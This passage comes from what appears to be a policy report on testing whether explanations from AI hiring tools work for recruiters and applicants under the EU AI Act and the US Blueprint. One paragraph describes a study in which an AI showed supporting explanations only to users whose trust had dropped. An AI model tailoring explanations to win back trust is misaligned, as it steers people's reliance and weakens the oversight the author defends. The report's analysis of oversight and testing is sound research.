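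The researchers then changed the chatbot. When someone drew a conclusion that the explanation couldn't support, the new version said so and explained why before giving an explanation that answered the question. In an online study with 316 people, this change significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. With the hiring tool, a recruiter who asked how much a language certificate would help other applicants would first learn that the "What if?" display covers only the current applicant.

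Nine interviews are too few to show how often extra explanations fail. But Kalff and Simbeck also warn that offering several explanations at once, to suit different levels of AI literacy, could make recruiting screens even more complex. In their experiment, adding just one explanation lowered some managers' scores.

### Explanation cards set out the limits in advance

The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues also state an explanation's limits, but before the reader makes a mistake. For a refused loan, the provider would build a card as follows:

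1. It states the decision and a change that would have reversed it, such as saving 100 Deutschmarks.
2. It works out how far the applicant's other circumstances can vary before this advice stops being true, and whether saving more than the suggested amount could count against the applicant. Readers tend to assume that more savings can't hurt and that small changes elsewhere don't matter.
3. It lists changes that might invalidate the advice, such as a new job.
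4. It describes which similar applicants would receive the same decision and advice. In the example, these are people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved. This guards against applying one person's explanation to everyone.

The second step involves finding a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each fact about the applicant, on either side of the suggested values, such that:

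f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

Here f(x) is the model's score for someone with the facts x, and t is the score needed for a loan. The fourth step involves finding a range of people around the refused applicant for whom:

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + suggested change)

Everyone in that range is refused now but would get the loan after making the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability provides no reliable information about how the model behaves. If the ranges are tiny, the advice has little practical use, and the card shows this. Only someone with access to the model can do these calculations, so the work falls to the provider. It can then insert the numbers into a text template automatically.

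Günther and colleagues link the cards to two items in Article 13(3), one on the system's capability to explain its output and the other on the information deployers need to interpret that output. The fit is a little loose because both items concern the instructions for use, which a provider writes once for the system, whereas each card accompanies a single decision. The instructions could describe how to read the cards, but the cards would mainly help the provider meet its design duty in Article 13(1).

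The loan model has a fixed threshold t, but a job applicant's rank depends on who else applies. A card for the "What if?" display would therefore need a warning that the advice may not hold for the next vacancy.

The study by Xuan and colleagues gives some reason to think cards might work, although nobody has tested them on readers yet. However, their chatbot corrected a particular person's mistake, while a card shows every caveat to everyone. Some recruiters, including the novices who need it most, may skip a four-paragraph card.

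### Automatic adaptation works best with a lot of information about the reader

Software could instead adapt the explanation to each reader. The most encouraging result comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), which changed only the order of the sentences. Its 122 participants first wrote responses to four situations, each described by six pieces of information, such as price and availability. Software estimated which pieces each person had emphasised and which they had mentioned together. It then used these estimates to order the six sentences of a new explanation about a recommendation.

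| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier responses | 86.5% |
| The reader's own responses, with a language model choosing the order | 73.0% |
| Another participant's responses | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |

Ordering the sentences based on the average reader worked no better than ordering them based on a stranger. Everyone received the same sentences, so nobody got less information. But the questions tested whether people had understood the information presented, which is easier than interpreting a ranking. The method also requires four short writing samples from each reader. An employer could collect these from its recruiters, but it would be unreasonable to ask a rejected applicant for them before explaining the rejection.

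Adapting to a reader's general level of expertise requires less information, but the results are weaker. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people taking a test rated a personalised AI assistant as slightly more helpful than the standard one (3.08 against 2.84) but less easy to understand (3.46 against 3.61). Experts thought the personalised version matched their level better, but non-experts preferred the standard version. The researchers suspect the personalised answers were too long and still contained too much jargon for beginners.

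Language models may also write explanations at the wrong level for the intended reader. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a model wrote explanations of task plans for non-experts, domain experts and AI experts, and people then tried to identify which group each explanation was for. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one, and had particular trouble recognising the explanations for non-experts. This is only indirect evidence of failure, because an explanation can be clear to beginners without seeming to be written for them.

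Tailoring can also serve the wrong goal. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI gave users an explanation supporting its recommendation only when their trust in it was 4 out of 10 or lower. The researchers wanted to stop people from ignoring good advice, and they also checked whether the explanations made people follow bad advice. But a recruiter using a hiring tool might distrust a ranking because the ranking is wrong. An explanation shown only to restore the recruiter's trust could undermine the oversight that Article 14 requires.

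All these methods require information about each reader. An employer that knows which recruiters need the simplest version could use this in those recruiters' performance reviews. For applicants, the employer would have to collect or guess information about their education or reading ability, and many would resent seeing it reflected in a rejection letter.

Adaptation may also conflict with equal treatment. If older applicants automatically receive a shorter text, they may understand it better but learn fewer of the reasons for their rejection. This would also violate the fairness condition in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, because an applicant's age would affect the explanation. Layers that every reader can open avoid both problems, because readers choose how much detail they see and nobody has to profile them. They are the better default unless automatic adaptation proves much more effective.

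### Article 4 requires support for training, not a result

Since the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, Article 4 of the AI Act has required providers and deployers only to support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee anyone's level of literacy. Their measures must take into account people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they use the system, and the people they use it on. The legislators weakened the duty because they thought a strict one did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

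The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers a company's own staff and others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. The hiring tool's provider therefore has to support literacy among its own employees, and the employer has to do the same for its recruiters. Article 4 does not require the provider to train its customers' recruiters, though the provider may offer training to reduce risks under Article 9.

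An employer could thus comply with Article 4 by holding a good workshop, even if five recruiters still can't read the ranking afterward. But from December 2027 it could not put those five in charge of oversight, because Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, a standard the amendment did not lower.

It is less clear that training works. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study by Chiang and Yin in which literacy training led people to rely on a model when it performed well and less when its output was uncertain or flawed. An employer would want recruiters to do the same, but the result concerns reliance on predictions, not the ability to read explanations.

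*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and education in the same experiment. Participants picked virtual mushrooms with the help of an AI app that classified them from pictures. Some also received explanations of the app's results, some received information on how the AI worked, and others received both or neither. People with explanations picked better and trusted the app more appropriately. Neither the information on how the AI worked nor people's existing knowledge of AI or mushrooms made a difference to performance.

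Even much longer training doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave some of them suggestions containing deliberate errors, and those physicians reasoned significantly worse than the others. Because all 44 had received the training, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse still.

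Training for a specific task may be more effective than a general course. According to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), several kinds of training have helped people recognise AI-generated images, but they often make people more suspicious of real ones too. Recruiters who practise spotting bad rankings might similarly start rejecting good ones, so an employer should test them on both good and bad rankings.

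For the hiring tool, the most promising training would be practice on real rankings with the "What if?" display, with feedback on each answer. Cau and Spano's loan participants had practised this way and seem to have benefited from counterfactuals. But none of these studies shows that training made a misleading display helpful.

### Restricting the display to competent staff

A provider can use the instructions to restrict the "What if?" display to recruiters who have certain knowledge, as long as its target customers usually employ such people. The employer then has to assign recruiters who have that knowledge.

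In the earlier example of 30 experts, 40 intermediate recruiters and 30 novices, the group interpreted 71% of rankings correctly with the explanation. If the employer takes the novices off the task, the remaining 70 recruiters interpret about 84% correctly, or (30 × 90 + 40 × 80) / 70. But each of them must handle 43% more rankings, and some may start to skim. A small firm with three recruiters, all new to ranking software, has nobody else to give the work to.

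The employer also has to identify which recruiters are competent. The HR managers' ratings of their own AI literacy were a poor guide, and years of experience are not a reliable one either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI.

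| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the percentages might differ in a real clinic.

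Experts can also be wrong when the AI is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was correct and they saw only its answer, the tutors were wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the public. When they saw a written explanation of the AI's reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The explanation's design therefore still matters when users are selected for their expertise.

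A short test on sample rankings, some of them wrong, would be a better criterion than a job title. The test would have to relate closely to the work, because one that mostly excluded older recruiters could lead to a claim of indirect discrimination.

### Having a person explain the decision

The employer can also put a person between the system and the reader. A competent analyst could review each shortlist for recruiters, which Articles 14 and 26 allow, and a caseworker could explain the rejection to applicants by phone. Neither Article 86 nor the Blueprint requires the explanation to come from software.

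Unlike a letter, a caseworker can notice that the applicant has misunderstood and explain again. Hummel and colleagues similarly want designers of hospital systems to explicitly consider the relationship between patients and the clinicians who use the predictions.

Offering calls to rejected applicants need not take a prohibitive amount of staff time. Suppose the employer rejects 180 applicants because the tool ranked them outside the top 20. If one in ten asks for a 15-minute call, the calls will take four and a half hours.

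The larger risk is that the caseworker also misreads the ranking and gives a wrong but convincing explanation. The experiments on physicians and radiologists suggest that even trained or experienced staff could do this. But the participants had to make decisions, not explain them to someone else, so the experiments provide no direct evidence of how well caseworkers would explain a ranking.

Hind and colleagues propose a way to use human explanations without a conversation. For each past case in the training data, an expert supplies a decision and a reason in suitable language, such as "insufficient salary". The model learns to predict both. Applicants would receive reasons that a person had written for readers like them, but each would only be the reason that the model associates with similar cases. It might not be what determined the result, and the Court of Justice requires controllers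 to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

### Recruiters can be chosen and trained, but applicants can't

These remedies suit Article 13 because the people who read the explanations under it work for the deployer. Suppose the provider adds a warning about the limits of the "What if?" display and instructs deployers to let only recruiters who pass a short test use it. If an ordinary personnel department can follow those instructions, the provider has a good argument that it has enabled deployers to interpret the output, even though some of their staff would fail the test.

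An employer can't restrict its rejection letters to people who understand AI. It can't realistically train applicants either, and Article 4 doesn't require it to. The legislators' reasons for the 2026 amendment include equipping "other affected persons" with AI skills, but the duty itself covers only staff and others who work with the system on a company's behalf. To explain decisions under Article 86, the employer therefore has to rely mainly on clearer text, alternative formats and people who can answer questions.

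The Blueprint covers both recruiters and applicants, so training and selecting users solves only part of the problem. It could help an employer meet the expectation that explanations are useful to the recruiters who operate the tool. For applicants, the explanation itself has to suit their language and reading level. Maxwell and Dumas also treat operators and affected people as separate audiences, and note that a reader's available time and technical expertise affect what an explanation should contain. A recruiter may read hundreds of rankings and improve with practice, while an applicant may receive only one explanation from that employer and have no chance to learn from misreading it.

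## How could a provider show, or a regulator check, that explanations work for their users?

A provider that adds a warning to its "What if?" display, or limits the display to recruiters who pass a test, still has to find out whether the change worked. Asking recruiters whether they like the display is easy but unreliable, since the HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment rated explanations more highly even when their scores fell.

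*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two better methods. An auditor can use a checklist of items such as whether overseers have had adequate training, or researchers can run an experiment in which they observe overseers at work and count how often the overseers catch the system's mistakes. The checklist is quick, but it can confirm that a training course took place without showing that anyone learned from it. The experiment measures what overseers can do, but it needs specialists, and the result may not hold in another workplace.

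### A test with wrong rankings and a pass mark

For the hiring tool, an experiment could run as follows.

1. The provider writes down who will read the display and what they will decide with it. These might be recruiters in ordinary personnel departments who reject applicants without a second opinion.
2. It chooses which groups to report separately, such as recruiters who are new to ranking software and those who have used it for a year. It sets a pass mark for each group and dates the plan before anyone takes the test.
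3. It randomly assigns the recruiters in each group to see rankings with or without the display, after the training a typical customer would give them.
4. Each recruiter works through 20 rankings. Six contain a planted error of a kind the tool really makes.
5. For each ranking, the recruiters answer factual questions and then decide whether to accept it, open more files or overrule it. The provider scores the answers and the decisions separately.
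6. It reports each group's final scores, and how many people in each group scored very badly.

The date on the plan matters because a provider that picks the pass mark after testing can always find one it has met. *How to Test for Compliance* similarly argues that in audits, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Article 9(8) of the AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand.

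The factual questions should target mistakes people are likely to make, such as believing that a language certificate would move every applicant up five places. Article 13(1) names two abilities, interpreting the output and using it appropriately. People's answers show whether they have the first, and their decisions show whether they have the second.

Without the planted errors, recruiters could score well by accepting every ranking. Even with them, a recruiter who accepts all 20 rankings is right 14 times (70%) but catches no errors, while one who rejects all 20 catches every error but is right only six times. The provider should therefore report two figures, the share of good rankings that recruiters accept and the share of bad ones that they catch. Together, they would reveal automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025)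 examines the legal consequences of naming it.

Six errors in 20 is probably more than a good tool would make. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so recruiters might catch a smaller share at work than in the test.

An employer could test its rejection letters in a similar way. Volunteers would read a letter about an invented applicant whose file contains a mistake, such as two years of experience instead of eight. The employer would then check whether they can name the main reason for the rejection and whether they notice the mistake, since an applicant who does neither can hardly contest the decision.

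### How many people the test needs

Suppose each recruiter judges a single ranking and is either right or wrong. Without the display, 50% are right, and the provider hopes that 65% will be right with it. The standard formula for the number of people in each arm of the experiment is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who are right without the display and p₂ the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. With these numbers:

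n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

The provider therefore needs about 167 recruiters in each arm, or 334 in all. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Comparing subgroup effects is much more expensive. Suppose the display raises experienced recruiters from 50% to 65% and leaves novices at 50%. To show that the effects differ, the provider has to compare two differences, and the chance variation in all four cells (each group with and without the display) adds up:

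n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 0.0225 ≈ 341

That makes 1,364 recruiters in all. Kalff and Simbeck had 410 managers, although they gained some precision by testing everyone twice.

If the pass mark applies to each group's final score, however, the provider doesn't need to show that the effects differ. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and 75% of a group would really get the ranking right. The number of people needed to show that the group is above the mark is:

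n = [1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² / 0.15² ≈ 78

Testing three groups would take 234 people. But with 80% power for each group, the chance that all three pass is 0.8³, or 51%, so a provider with a good display would fail about half the time. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 113 people per group, or 339 in all, which is still a quarter of the number needed to compare subgroup effects. A provider that only wants to know whether the groups pass can leave out the arm without the display, but it then won't know whether the display caused a poor result.

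These figures assume the provider must prove that each group is above the pass mark. If a regulator instead had to prove that a group was below it, providers would benefit from running tests too small to prove anything. A rule requiring user tests would therefore have to specify both the pass mark and who bears the burden of proof.

### What a small provider could do instead

A provider with a dozen customers can't easily recruit 339 people, but it can get more information from each participant by showing them ten rankings instead of one. How much this helps depends on how correlated each person's answers are. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance of each person's average score falls to (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10, or 28% of its former size. The basic comparison then needs 47 recruiters per arm instead of 167, and the comparison of subgroup effects needs 96 per cell instead of 341. But this test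 measures the average share of rankings that people get right, so it is less informative about how many recruiters can't use the explanations at all.

A small provider could also copy the way manufacturers test medical devices. 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers divide users into distinct groups and test at least 15 people from each. For an insulin pump, the groups might be nurses and patients at home. Participants carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, in realistic conditions and with no more training than real users would receive. Testers watch what participants do and ask them about anything in the instructions that can't be checked by watching.

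The manufacturer has to investigate why people made serious errors, and then redesign the device or instructions or justify the remaining risk, but the FDA sets no pass rate. Investigating errors suits small samples because finding a problem takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If a "What if?" display misleads 15% of novices, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁵) that it misleads at least one in a test of 15. The provider can then ask that person what went wrong.

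A test that finds no problems proves much less. If none of the 15 novices misread the display, the true rate of misreading could still plausibly be as high as 18%. A problem that affects 5% of novices has a 46% chance of not appearing in a test of this size.

The comparison with devices is also limited because a tester can see when a patient sets the wrong dose, but there may be no agreed correct ranking of 200 applicants. Planted errors help because the provider knows what it changed, but they don't show whether recruiters would notice a subtler injustice in a ranking the provider believes is right.

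EU rules on medicines are closer to a test of explanations, because they concern whether people understand a text. EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's packaging to reflect consultations with target patient groups. The European Commission's readability guideline describes a test with 20 people and, unlike the FDA, gives a pass mark. For each question, 90% of participants should be able to find the information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. This means that 81% of participants, or about 16 in 20, should both find and understand the information.

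Sixteen correct answers out of 20 is a rough measurement, compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. But the guideline shows that a regulator can set a numerical standard for understanding and that companies can work with it. A provider could reasonably argue that Article 13 doesn't require any particular test, because EU legislators wrote patient consultation into the law on medicines but put nothing similar in Article 13. That argument doesn't rule out using such a test as evidence.

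### For most hiring tools, the provider checks itself

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* describes the Spanish AI regulator's guide to this procedure. For hiring tools and most other Annex III systems, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment alone, so no outside body examines the display or the instructions. For a regulated product such as a medical device, the assessment follows the product's own safety law, which often involves an outside body.

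Sovrano and colleagues noticed the same arrangement in the 2021 proposal, where the provider evaluated conformity first and the authorities mostly got involved after the sale. They wanted any measure of explainability to suit different readers and give reproducible results, and they worried that subjective evaluations would not be reproducible. That is a fair objection to satisfaction surveys, but it applies less to factual questions with answers fixed in advance, because another tester could repeat them with new recruiters.

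The Act gives some support for including a test with people in the provider's own assessment. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that the system complies with the requirements in its section of the Act, which include Article 13. The technical documentation must also assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the output. It is difficult to see how a provider could establish that people can interpret a ranking without asking people. Still, neither provision mentions users as test subjects, and a provider could argue that the Act's metrics and thresholds refer to the system's accuracy.

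Existing guidance mostly omits testing with users. A non-binding guide to Article 13 from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), describes a transparent system as one that everyone who interacts with it can fully understand. It advises providers to adapt the language to each audience and to leave out information that would confuse users. It lists 32 documents that a provider or deployer could prepare, including manuals, risk plans and performance reports. None of them is a test of whether users understand the explanations, so a provider could prepare all 32 without finding out which information confuses novices.

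*Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, similarly matches Article 13 to practices such as explanation techniques, standard model descriptions and monitoring. It says providers should consider deployers' knowledge before writing the instructions, but doesn't mention checking afterwards whether deployers understood them.

Some proposals replace readers with calculations. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, defines an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of a system's decisions for which no available explanation reaches a set quality. The quality score has three components:

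quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement between methods + 0.2 × stability over time

In Pathak's fraud-detection example, 23% of decisions fell short overall, but 62% did in the riskiest category, so the breakdown was far more informative than the average. A provider could use the score to detect that SHAP and another method disagree about an applicant, but not to check whether a recruiter understands either explanation. Pathak includes a separate check against human experts, but experts aren't the readers most likely to struggle.

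Pathak presents the framework as a way to comply with Article 13, and wrongly dates the article's application to August 2026. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warned in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that compliance could become a "box-ticking" exercise in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards. A pass mark for user understanding could have the same effect if providers trained recruiters on the exact questions. An authority could reduce that risk by choosing some of the rankings and questions itself.

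### What the draft standards say about user testing

Harmonised standards could settle what evidence a provider needs, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. Only one is available so far, the quality-management standard EN 18286. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, so following it would not show that a recruiter can understand a ranking.

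The European Commission has also requested standards on transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. In December 2025, AESIA's guide referred to a single document covering both subjects and logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The standards bodies have since divided it into three parts. The May 2026 draft of the first part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists all three parts as under development.

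The transparency part, prEN 18229-2, matters most for Article 13. It was still a draft on 3 November 2026, according to *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a briefing from the German engineering association VDE. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The summary does not mention user testing. A standard for every sector is unlikely to specify how many recruiters must understand a ranking, but it could require providers to set their own pass mark and test against it.

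The human-oversight part looks more promising. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, lists a clause on "Testing for automation bias". Other clauses cover support for interpreting outputs and training material for the people who oversee the system. Automation bias is a human tendency, so a serious test for it would need human participants. But the clause takes up less than a page, and its heading could describe either a checklist or an experiment. DIN gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, and the wording may still change.

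If the final standards require no user tests, a provider that follows them could claim the presumption of conformity without testing its display on any users. The presumption applies only where a standard covers the Act's requirements, so an authority might argue that the standard covers what the instructions contain but not whether people understand them. The drafts on logging and human oversight each end with an annex that matches their clauses to the Act, and such an annex could settle whether the standard covers understanding.

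Outsiders find it hard to follow how the standards are being written. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements could also recommend user tests. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines among its plans for 2026.

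### After the sale, authorities can ask for the evidence

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on whether a system in use still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13. The hiring tool's provider, for example, could ask employers how often recruiters overrule the ranking. The logging draft has clauses on recording events for post-market monitoring and for helping deployers monitor the system.

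If recruiters overrule 1% of the tool's rankings, the tool may be very good or the recruiters may trust it too much. To find out which, the provider could have an independent recruiter reassess the candidates in 100 accepted rankings without seeing the tool's output. If this review finds serious errors in ten of the rankings, the recruiters are probably not using the output appropriately.

Providers must also report serious incidents, and a deployer that can't reach the provider must report them itself, as AESIA explains in another guide. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A recruiter's misreading of a chart might therefore lead to a serious incident if it caused a series of discriminatory rejections, but the misreading alone is not one.

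Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale. They can demand the technical documentation and order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act, including a rejected job applicant, can complain to them. The authorities will be able to use these powers to enforce Article 13 once it applies to hiring tools.

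An authority is unlikely to enlist hundreds of recruiters to test every product. *How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining the two methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. An authority could first ask the provider for its list of intended users, pass marks and test results. If the provider has none of these, or complaints point to a particular group, the authority could have 15 members of that group try the display. It would need a larger test only if the provider disputed the result.

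A provider that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000, which might be less than the cost of a large experiment. A provider that ran two tests and handed over only the favourable one would risk a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which applies to giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

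Small providers can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to European Parliament Research. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. A small provider could agree a pass mark there before spending money on a test. Nobody has settled how often a provider should repeat the test, but it would be sensible to do so when the display is redesigned or the system moves into a new market.

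### In the US, no agency has the job of checking

Under the Blueprint, developers should assess their explanations and publish the results, but no agency is responsible for checking that they do. The White House office that wrote it advises on policy and has no power to inspect companies. The Blueprint also says developers should give independent evaluators, including researchers, journalists, inspectors general and outside auditors, access to their automated systems.

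A company takes a greater risk by falsely reporting test results than by reporting nothing, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat the false report as deceptive. State attorneys general often have similar powers, and Colorado's may also be able to use the compliance records that companies must keep. But these powers do little to make companies test their explanations, because a company that has never run a test has no results to misreport.

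Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have a recent independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It does not examine whether recruiters or applicants understand the tool's explanations, but a city or state could require this in a similar law.

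Until a regulator asks for test results, customers are best placed to ask for them. An employer with 100 recruiters, unlike a rejected applicant, has the bargaining power to make a purchase conditional on seeing results for novices. It can also repeat a small version of the test with its own staff.
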